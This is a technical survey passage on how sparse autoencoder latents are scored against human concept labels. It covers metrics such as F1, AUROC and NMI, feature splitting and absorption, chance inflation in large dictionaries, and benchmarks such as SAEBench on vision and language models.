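Zero is a natural threshold for SAE latents, since most are inactive on most inputs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), which tests latents on chess positions, instead searches for the threshold that best fits each label. Searching can raise the latents' scores, but it also gives each latent more chances to fit the labels by luck.

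Pooling usually takes the maximum or the average of a latent's activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses the maximum over passages of up to 64 tokens. The maximum suits a latent that fires on one telling word, but long passages give a latent more chances to fire by accident. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in 47% of 64-token passages. The average is less sensitive to accidental firing, but one telling word hardly changes it in a long text.

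A label can also cover much more of the input than a latent responds to. *InterPLM* (2024), a study of SAEs on protein models, describes a latent for tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The latent picked out two amino acids in every labelled region of the test set, but each region is hundreds of amino acids long, so recall was only 0.011. The study then calculated precision per amino acid and recall per region, which raised recall to 1.0. This seems fair because the latent did find every region, but it is also lenient because one correct amino acid is enough to count a region as found.

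In step 5, all parts of a larger item have to stay on the same side of the split. *ESSI* (2026), for example, keeps all patches from an image together. Otherwise, a latent that responds to one particular image could appear to generalise.

### What each score rewards

Suppose annotators labelled 100 of 1,000 tokens as place names, and a latent fires on 45 tokens, 40 of which are place names. The latent has 40 true positives (TP), 5 false positives (FP) and 60 false negatives (FN).

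| Score | How to compute it | This latent | What scores well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.89 | Firing only on the label, however rarely |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.40 | Firing wherever the label applies, whatever else sets it off |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.55 | High precision and high recall together |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.38 | The same as F1, on a harsher scale |
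| AUROC | Chance that a random labelled token activates the latent more than a random unlabelled one, with ties counting half | 0.70 | Ranking labelled tokens above others, with no threshold needed |

The AUROC is calculated as if the latent always fired at the same strength. F1 and IoU rank latents in the same order on any one label, because $\text{IoU} = F_1/(2 - F_1)$. The IoU cut-off of 0.04 in *Network Dissection* is therefore equivalent to an F1 of about 0.08.

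AUROC can overstate how well a latent matches a rare label. For example, a latent might activate most strongly on 90 tokens that are not place names, then on all 100 place names, then on the remaining 810 tokens. Each place name still outranks 810 of the 900 tokens that are not place names, so AUROC is 0.90. Average precision is stricter. It is the mean of the precision values at each place name in the ranking, which is only 0.33 here.

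Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, use average precision alongside two simpler measures. Purity@k is the share of a latent's $k$ strongest patches that carry the same label, with $k = 16$. A latent can score high on purity even if it misses most of a category. Coverage is the share of labels for which some latent reaches an average precision of 0.3. On the scene photographs of ADE20K, k-means had higher purity than a basic SAE (0.80 to 0.75) but covered only 3% of the labels, compared with 26% for the SAE.

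A full clustering needs scores for the whole partition. The simplest version of purity gives each cluster its most common label and counts the share of items that carry it (Laina and colleagues' entropy-based purity follows the same idea). Normalised mutual information (NMI) compares clusters $C$ with labels $L$ through

$$\mathrm{NMI}(C, L) = \frac{I(C;L)}{\tfrac12\big(H(C) + H(L)\big)},$$

as *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) sets out. $I$ is the mutual information, meaning how much uncertainty about the label disappears once the cluster is known, and $H$ is entropy. NMI penalises needless splitting to some extent: dividing a pure "person" cluster into "face" and "skier" leaves $I$ unchanged and raises $H(C)$.

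Purity and NMI both favour large numbers of clusters. If each of 1,000 tokens has its own cluster and there are ten equally common labels, purity is a perfect 1 and NMI is $2\log 10/(\log 10 + \log 1000) = 0.5$, even though no tokens have been grouped together. *Adjusted* mutual information subtracts the average score of randomly shuffled clusters of the same sizes, which reduces the score in this example to zero. According to *FastAMI* (2023), even the adjusted version favours larger numbers of clusters when the reference labels stay fixed, as they do in a benchmark. In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) tested popular algorithms for finding communities in networks and found that the choice between standard and corrected scores significantly affected which algorithm looked best.

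A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the label. A one-latent probe fits a slope and an offset to a single latent's activation. Beattie and colleagues fit one for every pair of latent and label, then keep the latent with the lowest loss for each label. A $k$-latent probe uses a weighted sum of $k$ latents, so it can combine weak signals. A probe on the full activation shows whether the information is present, while a good score at small $k$ means that the dictionary has concentrated it in a few latents. *ESSI* finds the smallest $k$ whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on every latent. This target is meaningful only if examples with and without the label are about equally common. When 10% of tokens are place names, always answering "no" is 90% accurate, which exceeds the 89.3% target set by a 94%-accurate probe on every latent.

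Averaging over labels can also keep the maximum score below 1. A common test for models that play Othello has 192 labels for the contents of the squares. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) points out that only 128 of these labels ever apply in its setup, but the average still divides by 192. A perfect dictionary would therefore score 0.667.

### Feature splitting

Now suppose the dictionary has a second latent like the first, which also fires on 45 tokens and gets 40 right, with no overlap between the two. Perhaps one responds to cities and the other to countries. Each has an F1 of 0.55. Join them by OR, so that the pair counts as active when either latent fires, and it makes 90 predictions, of which 80 are correct:

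$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 80}{90 + 100} \approx 0.84.$$

This is feature splitting, and a score that allows only one latent per label will mark the dictionary down for it.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for a latent for tokens that start with L in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and found two, one for capital "L" and one for lower-case "l". To detect such splits, they added latents to a probe one at a time and counted a split whenever F1 rose by more than 0.03. This test counted L as split but not N. They don't regard splitting as necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and a researcher may well prefer to keep them separate.

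However, allowing unlimited combinations would make the score worthless, because a dictionary with one latent per word could reproduce any category of words by combining enough latents. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) addresses this on board games by combining only latents that have high precision for the property being scored. A latent for a common arrangement of pieces can then help reconstruct several squares, even though it misses most positions in which each square is occupied.

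### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

Klotz and colleagues' algorithm, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, builds the combination one latent at a time and stops when adding another no longer helps. It works on strings of yes-or-no values. Let $y$ be the string for the label, $z_l$ the string for latent $l$, and $k$ the maximum number of latents.

1. Set the residual $r$ (the labelled items still to be explained) to $y$. Start with a prediction $\hat y$ that says "no" everywhere and an empty set of latents.
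2. Choose the latent whose answers best match the residual, $l^* = \arg\max_l F_\beta(r, z_l)$.
3. Remove from the residual every item on which that latent fires: $r \leftarrow r \wedge \neg z_{l^*}$.
4. Add the latent to the prediction by OR: $\hat y \leftarrow \hat y \vee z_{l^*}$.
5. Compare the new prediction with the *whole* label. If its F1 is no higher than before, discard the latent and stop.
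6. Otherwise keep the latent and return to step 2, until there are $k$.

The score in step 2 is a version of F1 with adjustable weight,

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Values of $\beta$ below 1 favour precision. To see why this matters, add a sloppy third latent that fires on 150 tokens, including the same 80 place names that the first two find between them. Its F1 is 0.64, so with $\beta = 1$ the algorithm chooses it first. The two precise latents then have nothing left to contribute, and the result stays at 0.64. With $\beta = 0.5$, a precise latent scores 0.71 against 0.57 for the sloppy one. The algorithm takes one precise latent, then the other, and reaches 0.84. Klotz and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data: $\beta = 1$ started high and stalled early, and they settled on 0.5.

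Step 3 keeps out redundant latents. Once the algorithm has explained a token, any further latent that fires on it counts as an error against the residual. Taking the $k$ best individual latents doesn't prevent this redundancy, and in Klotz and colleagues' tests its scores fell steadily as $k$ grew. They recommend $k = 3$. When they allowed up to 20 latents for labels such as bill shape in bird photographs, half the labels needed five or fewer.

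(Their printed formula for the final score joins the latents by AND, which is presumably a slip, because the algorithm and the text use OR. Under AND, the city and country latents would score zero.)

Joining latents by OR suits categories that have split into subcategories, like capital and lower-case L, but not concepts that require several features at once. Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with "striped belly", which an SAE might represent with one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Joining those by OR picks out every stripe and every belly, not just striped bellies. A $k$-latent probe could handle this case, since the threshold on its weighted sum can be set above the level either latent reaches alone.

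### Feature absorption and concept hierarchies

Chanin and colleagues studied feature absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One "starts with S" latent has an F1 of 0.81 but does not activate on "short". A separate latent for "short" does activate, and its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity with the probe. But the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

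To check that the model uses the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent, they switched off the latent and measured how much less the model favoured S over other letters when asked for the word's first letter. No other latent had nearly as large an effect. After they removed that component from the latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues also reproduced the effect of the sparsity penalty on a small scale. They built artificial activations from four known features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature (the narrow one) occur only alongside another (the broad one), as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The broad feature's latent now fired when the broad feature was present and the narrow one was absent, and the narrow latent's direction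 became the sum of the two features' directions.

For real SAEs, they define an absorption rate. They collect tokens that a linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the letter's main latents stay silent, and switch off the other latents to find which one matters most. A token counts as absorbed if that latent points slightly towards the probe (cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0. The rate is

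$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the linear probe gets right}}.$$

They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. The measure probably underestimates the problem, since it doesn't count cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent fires only weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the information to another token. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released. The rate rose with both sparsity and dictionary size.

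Absorption lowers recall in a matching score, and adding latents to the match is a poor fix. Two latents were enough to repair the split between "L" and "l", but "starts with S" might need a separate latent for every absorbed word, each raising recall only slightly.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether broad and narrow latents can coexist. They trained six kinds of SAE on three image encoders and, for nearly all of them, linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was usually active when the child was. They hold that in a good hierarchy, a child such as "tennis racket" should be more specific than its parent, "tennis", and resemble the parent's other children. The parent should be active whenever the child is, generally at least as strongly, and their activation strengths should rise together.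 An active parent should also usually have an active child.

An ordinary TopK SAE did well on semantic measures, with about a third of its latents fitting into the graph and children mostly more specific than their parents. But even when parent and child were both active, the parent's activation tended to be weaker when the child's was stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this "soft" absorption, and it persisted in SAEs designed to prevent the usual kind of absorption. Most hierarchies had only two levels, except in a Matryoshka SAE with nested limits on the number of active latents. An SAE with a built-in hierarchy kept parents and children active together, but its children were often no more specific than their parents.

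Because the links depend on joint activation, the graph cannot contain the worst cases of absorption. "Starts with S" and "short" would never be linked, since absorption stops them from firing together. Soft absorption also makes the threshold matter more, because a weakened parent still counts as active if the threshold is zero but may not under a rule that keeps only the strongest activations.

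### Why larger dictionaries get luckier

Every extra latent is another chance to match a label by accident. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a general version of the problem. If $m$ independent tries each give a score from a standard normal distribution, the probability that the best is no higher than $t$ is $\Phi(t)^m$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability for one try. A typical best score is the $t^*$ at which

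$$1 - \Phi(t^*) = \frac{1}{m}.$$

For 128 tries it is about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, and for 4,096 it is about 3.5.

In the place-name example, a latent that fires on 100 tokens at random will hit 10 place names on average, for an F1 of 0.10. The standard deviation is just under 3 tokens, so the best of 128 such latents should hit about 17 place names, and the best of 4,096 about 20. The best F1 therefore rises from 0.17 to 0.20 even though every latent fires at random. Real latents are not independent, which reduces the effective number of tries, but adding latents still biases the best score upward. Klotz and colleagues confirmed this bias with untrained SAEs, whose weights are random. Their matching scores rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 latents on every combination of dataset and image model.

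Their correction is to run the same matching on an untrained SAE and subtract its score:

$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \text{MATCHScore} - F_{1,\text{rng}}.$$

Researchers have other ways to account for high scores that arise by chance. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searched 1,089 locations in a language model for the best representation of demographic identity. To estimate how high the best score could be by chance, it shuffled the labels repeatedly and recorded the best score each time. It also chose locations using three prompt templates and scored them on a fourth. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tightened its significance test in proportion to the number of latents tested and required an AUROC of at least 0.6, among other criteria.

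Scoring on held-out data removes luck in the sample, so the lucky latent above would fall back to about 10 hits on fresh tokens. But an untrained latent is a random direction in real activations, and some random directions do point roughly towards "place name". A larger random dictionary is more likely to contain such a direction, which would keep its good score on new data. Subtracting the untrained SAE's score removes that advantage too, so the corrected score measures what training added.

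Subtracting the untrained score leaves larger dictionaries less room to improve, because their untrained scores are higher. A trained SAE can gain at most 0.8 if the untrained score is 0.2, but only 0.6 if it is 0.4. Adjusted mutual information avoids this distortion by also dividing by the largest possible gain, and the same step would be easy to add here.

### Comparing directions with concept cones

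All these scores compare when a latent fires with when a label applies, whereas Rocchi and colleagues compare directions. Their reference is a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts human-labelled concepts and then classifies the image from those predictions. Training it gives a direction $v_i$ in activation space for each labelled concept. They then test whether $v_i$ can be built from the SAE's directions.

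They allow only non-negative amounts, because SAE latents cannot be negative. Everything one can build this way from a dictionary $D$ forms its concept cone,

$$\mathcal{C}_D = \{\alpha^\top D : \alpha \ge 0\}.$$

Two directions in a plane give a wedge, for example. For each $v_i$, Rocchi and colleagues find the amounts $\alpha_i$ that minimise $\lVert v_i - \alpha_i^\top D\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\alpha_i\rVert_1$, so that the recipe is both accurate and short. Coverage (a different measure from Beattie and colleagues' score of the same name) is the share of the labelled directions' total squared length that these recipes recover:

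$$\text{Cov} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \alpha_i^\top D\rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i\rVert_2^2}.$$

This measure allows for splitting, since a labelled concept can be the sum of several latents. However, untrained SAEs score higher on it than trained ones. With ResNet-50 activations on ImageNet, coverage was 0.87 for a random SAE and 0.17 for a trained one. The geometry suggests this is because random directions are spread out, while trained ones concentrate where the data are. For example, non-negative combinations of three directions spaced evenly around a circle can produce any vector in the plane, but three that point roughly the same way can produce only those in a narrow wedge.

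Rocchi and colleagues therefore add other measures. One tests how well a linear map predicts the labelled concepts from the latents; the trained SAE explained 71% of the variance and the random one 32%. Another takes each SAE direction's best correlation with any labelled direction and averages these over the dictionary. This measure conflicts somewhat with their aim of using labels as a *partial* reference, because a valid latent for something outside the label set lowers the average. It also uses the absolute value of the correlation, so a latent that points directly away from a labelled concept counts as a perfect match, even though the cone could not use it. They say that none of the measures is sufficient alone.

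### The rediscovery argument

High matching scores matter most to researchers who want to find something new. Beattie and colleagues note that nobody can check a genuinely new discovery against an answer key, so they test whether a method finds known categories with the labels withheld. The argument behind such rediscovery tests goes roughly like this:

1. Without using labels, the method finds concepts that match known categories.
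2. Nothing in the method favours known categories over unknown ones.
3. So it will find unknown categories too.

The first premise depends on the labels, and some labels are wrong. In Beattie and colleagues' butterfly data, the picture that most strongly activated a latent for one species was a mislabelled specimen of another. Other labels draw distinctions that the latents do not make. Klotz and colleagues matched latents to "orange upperparts", but three of the four images with the strongest activations showed birds with orange *underparts*. Such errors mostly lower the score, but they can also raise it. The latent that best matched "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes in general, and counted as correct whenever the picture contained a ball.

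Labels are also incomplete, so a valid concept outside the label set gets no credit. *Network Dissection* noted this limitation in 2017. In *InterPLM*, for example, a group of latents had no match in the protein database used, but the researchers recognised that they responded to glycosyltransferases, a family of enzymes. This offers the argument some support, since the SAE had found a real category that the labels lacked, although biologists already knew of it.

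The second premise is the weakest, because Beattie and colleagues withheld labels from training but then used them to choose among the trained SAEs and among the network's layers. Someone exploring unlabeled data could not choose this way. For the scene tests, they also trained their SAEs on ImageNet, which people assembled by category.

Even without labels, an SAE's loss favours frequent patterns, because explaining them reduces the total error most. When Beattie and colleagues looked for ten labelled body parts in photographs of fish, average precision was higher for parts that filled more patches, and rare parts were much harder to find. People tend to label what is common and easy to see, so a category that nobody has named is more likely to be rare or subtle. The rate at which a method rediscovers labelled categories therefore probably overstates its chances of finding unknown ones.

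Beattie and colleagues' scene labels have 151 classes and their SAEs have 16,384 latents, so keeping the best latent for each class examines less than 1% of the dictionary. If most of the other latents are noise, one that represents an unknown category could be among them and still be very hard to find.

Beattie and colleagues' butterfly experiment addresses this better than their matching scores do. Some *Heliconius* butterflies of different species have evolved almost identical wings, and biologists have spent decades finding small differences between them. For three such pairs of species, Beattie and colleagues ranked latents by how well each separated the two species, using $|2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1|$. The ranking used species labels but no labels for wing traits. A co-author who specialises in these butterflies then examined the top five latents for each pair. Three to five of them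 corresponded to known diagnostic traits, always including the highest-ranked one.

These traits are subtle, so the result partly answers the worry that SAEs find only obvious features. But the traits were already known, the test covered only three pairs of butterflies, and the expert knew what to look for. Any new discovery would be among the latents in those lists that matched no known trait. Beattie and colleagues leave that search to future work, so we don't yet know whether those latents respond to something new on the wings or to nothing of interest.

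## Tests on language: sentiment, named entities and topics

Text labels apply to different lengths of text. A part-of-speech tag such as "noun" applies to a single word. A named-entity tag such as "person" or "place" applies to one or more consecutive words, as in "New York City". Sentiment labels usually apply to a sentence or a review, and topic labels apply to a document. AG News, a collection of news articles that many studies use, has four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology.

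Language models compute activations for tokens, so only word-level labels correspond to them directly. For a longer text, the researcher has to choose one activation to represent the whole. BERT has a special marker token for this. In models that read from left to right, researchers often use the last token, because it is the only one whose activation can reflect the whole text. They can also average over all tokens. A concept may fail to match the label "positive review" only because the researcher looked for it at the wrong token.

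Tests on text also tend to mix two questions. One is whether a probe can predict the label using any number of concepts from the dictionary, and the other is whether a single concept corresponds to the label. For example, a dictionary might have latents for dull plots, good acting and wasted money, but none for sentiment. A probe could still predict a review's sentiment very well by combining them. Even a very accurate probe is weak evidence that the dictionary is good, since a probe on the raw activations might have done just as well.

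### BERT's clusters and linguistic tags

The oldest of these tests concerns single concepts. In Dalvi and colleagues' comparison, parts of speech matched the most BERT clusters (30%), followed by casing, or whether words are capitalised (23%). Tags for meaning matched 10%, and the categories of WordNet, a large dictionary of word relations, matched 4%.

The result depends heavily on how fine the labels are. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of the same clusters that matched a tag rose from 30% to 50%. For example, a cluster that mixes singular and plural nouns matches the broad noun tag but not the finer ones.

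Their 90% rule also sets no minimum for the share of a tag's words that a cluster must contain, so a cluster of places in Germany and a cluster of baseball players both match "proper noun". This explains how grammar could be the best-matching scheme even though 152 of the 174 labels that the annotators came up with were about meaning and only one was about syntax. Most clusters that match a part of speech are probably small groups of related words that happen to share that part of speech.

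Nobody had tagged the news text by hand, so Dalvi and colleagues trained BERT-based classifiers to do it. If BERT confuses two kinds of words, the clusters and the tags may share that confusion, which will then count as agreement in the score. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022), a follow-up, used the same 90% rule and also tagged its text with BERT-based classifiers. The effect is probably small for parts of speech, which such classifiers tag well, but it could matter more for subtler tagging schemes.

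The high score for casing shows how a concept can match a label through spelling. Suppose 100 of 1,000 words are names, and another 50 words are capitalised because they start a sentence. A concept that contains every capitalised word has an F1 of 0.80 for "name". A concept that contains only 40 names of people has an F1 of 0.57, even though it is the one specific to names. One of BERT's clusters contains superlative adjectives ending in "-est", and we can't determine from tags whether the words are grouped by their grammar or by those three letters.

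### Reading a label from the whole dictionary

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whole SAE dictionaries on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy, whether a headline made the front page and whether an athlete plays basketball. They passed each text through Google's Gemma 2 9B and ran the last token's activation through an SAE. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a probe on those. For comparison, they trained five ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, on the raw activation.

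For each of 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose a method, once from five ordinary classifiers and once from those five plus the SAE probes, then compared the two choices on test data. Choosing the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would have given SAEs an unfair advantage. When SAE probes were available, the researchers chose one for 14 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

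SAE probes did no better with very little training data (as few as two examples) or with classes of very unequal size. When some training labels were wrong, logistic regression beat the SAE probes on average. Logistic regression also did better when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

This is strong evidence that SAEs don't make better classifiers, but weak evidence about whether their latents are real concepts. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can make the activation's information easier to use but can't add to it. This should help most when examples are few, because a ready-made "happy" latent leaves the probe almost nothing to learn, but having few examples also makes that latent harder to find. With two "yes" and two "no" examples, a latent that fires on a random 10% of texts has a 0.8% chance of firing on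 exactly the two "yes" examples. If every latent in a dictionary of 16,000 fired this way, about 130 would look perfect by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's "true" representations might help only a little.

Their study also shows how much the results depend on the baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary classifiers on just 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes instead used each latent's maximum over all tokens, they won on 19.6%, but the ordinary classifiers were still limited to the last token. The figure dropped to 8.7% once the ordinary classifiers included a probe that could also draw on every token.

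### What the best single latents respond to

Kantamneni and colleagues then searched an SAE with about 131,000 latents for the best single latent for each task. Some of the latents they found made sense for the task. For example, the best latent for telling whether a historical figure is male responds to mentions of women, which separates the two groups as well as responding to mentions of men would.

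Other latents matched a concept through its wording. One latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on the task of spotting the phrase "living room", but this fell to 0.64 when the test sentences were in French. When the phrase was translated into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French. The 0.99 is valid because the original task was about an English phrase, but naming the latent "living rooms" based on that score would misdescribe what it detects.

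Some matches had nothing to do with the subject of the label. The best latent for headlines from the Obama years (AUROC 0.78) responds to strings of numbers. A latent that separated AI-written from human-written text (0.82) fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the probe used the last token. Logistic regression on the raw activations relied on the same difference, so the fault lies with the dataset. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* raises a related doubt about whether a latent can distinguish the meanings of one word.

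A latent can also match a concept well but have an inaccurate description. One latent identified places in Italy almost perfectly (0.99), but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone browsing the dictionary by description would have missed it.

A latent can also score poorly because the labels are wrong. One latent seemed to detect bad grammar but reached an AUROC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that people marked as grammatical or not. Many of its apparent errors were ungrammatical sentences labeled "grammatical". Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences the latent agreed with the majority more often than logistic regression did, perhaps because a single latent has too little freedom to fit the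 mistakes in its training labels. The 25% may be too high, since an earlier check with native speakers had found 13%, but even at that rate 0.76 understates how well the latent tracks grammar.

### SAEBench and the one-latent probe

*SAEBench* is the most widely ranging test of SAEs on text. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built it because most new SAE designs had aimed at better reconstruction for a given sparsity, and it was unclear whether this led to better concepts. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Each goes through eight tests:

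- **Reconstruction:** how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the real activation.
- **Automated interpretation:** whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when it fires.
- **Sparse probing:** how well one, two or five latents predict a label such as sentiment.
- **Absorption:** how often a "starts with S" latent stays silent on a word that another latent has taken over.
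- **RAVEL:** whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there.
- **Spurious correlation removal:** whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted concept from a classifier.
- **Targeted probe perturbation:** whether switching off the latents for one class leaves the other classes alone.
- **Unlearning:** whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and little else.

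Sparse probing picks latents as Kantamneni and colleagues did, but its main result uses just one latent, so it tests whether a single latent captures a concept. The scores hardly separated the SAEs, falling in a narrow range across designs, sizes and levels of sparsity. Gao and colleagues had similarly found their own 61-task version "quite noisy".

Every SAE clearly beat single neurons, which scored 0.65 on Gemma. Single neurons are a weak baseline, because there is no particular reason for a network to store "positive sentiment" in one neuron. This result is compatible with that of Kantamneni and colleagues. One latent usually matches a label better than one neuron does, but a probe with access to every neuron does at least as well as a probe on many latents.

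Large SAEs of the basic ReLU design with more than 200 latents active at a time, which is more than researchers normally allow, scored highest on one-latent probing. This was unexpected because basic ReLU SAEs did worse than the others on five of the eight tests. A likely reason is that latents that fire more often cover more of a broad label like "positive". If so, choosing an SAE by this score would favour broad latents over specific ones.

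Spurious correlation removal gives a better idea of whether a concept sits in one place. Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it learned to use gender as well as profession. They then switched off a small set of latents (20 in the main results) that were most closely tied to gender, and tested the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

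$$S = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{a_{\text{unbiased}} - a_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracy on profession before and after the change, and $a_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If gender is spread over 200 latents, switching off 20 leaves most of it in place. For most designs this score got worse as the dictionary grew, which is what feature splitting would cause. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries, generally improved with size and led on most of the concept tests despite slightly worse reconstruction.

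However, the Matryoshka advantage on this test disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents professions and spelling only weakly, in which case no dictionary could have found them. SAEs trained on a trained model did beat SAEs trained on a randomly initialised one on nearly all the tests.

Results like these can also change with details of training. In the first release of the benchmark, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other designs. They had the most absorption after Karvonen and colleagues improved the training. Karvonen and colleagues think the earlier result arose because many latents were dead.

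### Sentiment in many pieces

Sentiment is a broad label, and discovery methods tend to divide it up. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* measured the share of final-layer clusters that consisted of either positive or negative sentences. It was 78% for BERT, 95% for its relative RoBERTa and 67% for a chat version of Llama 2. Sentiment therefore organises much of the space, but it is spread across many positive and negative clusters. A rule that keeps only the best cluster for each label would miss nearly all of this structure.

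Some methods deliberately split labels into narrower concepts. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) introduced ClassifSAE, an SAE for models that classify sentences. It is trained alongside a small classifier that must reproduce the language model's decisions from a subset of the latents. The method is therefore partly supervised, but by the model's predictions rather than human labels. A penalty discourages any latent from firing on more than 10% of sentences.

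This penalty alone rules out a good match with sentiment. If half of all film reviews are positive, a latent that fires on 10% of reviews, all of them positive, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2. Its F1 is 0.33, the highest possible within the limit. Together, five such latents could still cover every positive review. Le Bail and colleagues wanted this kind of detail because different ideas in a text can lead to the same label. On AG News, for example, ClassifSAE found one concept for technology companies and another for cybersecurity and spam.

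The study evaluated concepts without comparing them with the labels, by measuring how often switching off a concept changed the model's decision on sentences where the concept was active. It also used a separate language model to measure how similar those sentences were. It compared five methods, with 20 concepts each, on seven language models and four datasets (AG News, film reviews and two sets of tweets).

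ClassifSAE's concepts had the most similar sentences on six of the seven models, and ConceptSHAP's were slightly ahead on the other. The concepts' effect on decisions depended on the language model. On BERT, switching off one ClassifSAE concept changed 10% of decisions, compared with 2% for an ordinary TopK SAE and 30% for HI-Concept, which is trained specifically to find concepts with large effects. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 18% for ClassifSAE, 16% for the ordinary SAE and only 7% for HI-Concept. HI-Concept's concepts were also much less specific, as they were active on about 40% to 60% of sentences.

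### Separating classes

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared SAE latents with a model's neurons in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They took the 80 most active neurons or latents for each label and counted how many all the labels shared. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among Gemma 2 2B's neurons and 18% among an SAE's latents.

A neuron can be active for several labels but at different strengths, so they also devised a score based on the full range of activations. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a latent's activation on inputs with label $i$, let $M$ be the average of these distributions over all $k$ labels, and let $H$ be entropy. Then

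$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

$D$ is 0 if the latent behaves identically for every label and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. With two labels, a latent that is simply on for 80% of one class and 20% of the other scores 0.53. Averaging over all neurons or latents gave these results for Gemma:

| Labels | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
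|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| AG News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| DBpedia (14 types of encyclopedia entry) | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Emotions improved least, perhaps because they have fewer telltale words than sports or place names.

These gains may be inflated, though. Fereidouni and colleagues give a latent the full score of 1 whenever all its activations come from one label. A latent that fires on only one article therefore scores 1 whatever it responds to. With four equally common topics, a latent that fires on two random articles has a 25% chance of scoring 1. Larger and sparser dictionaries have more of these rarely active latents and also score higher. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would show how much of the gain arises by chance.

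A latent's high score can be valid even if the latent doesn't match a label. For example, a latent for penalty kicks fires only on sports stories, so it separates the topics well, but it misses most sports stories.

Their tests of removing a concept are more informative. They suppressed the latents or neurons for one label and measured how much more accuracy fell for that label than for the others. The SAE did better than the neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons when they weakened each activation in proportion to how typical it was of the label, but in only 19 of 40 when they switched the latents off completely. The concepts evidently still share latents, and removing one cleanly requires information about activation strength, which an on-or-off match would ignore.

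*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure isolation with a single number, the Feature Monosemanticity Score. According to the summary in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026), the score is based on how removing or adding latents changes the classification of a concept. Suppose one latent identifies toxic comments with 85% accuracy. If the rest of the dictionary does equally well without it, other latents also store the information. If adding more latents raises accuracy to 95%, the first latent had only part of the concept. "Toxic" has its own latent only if removing that latent lowers accuracy a lot and adding others raises it little.

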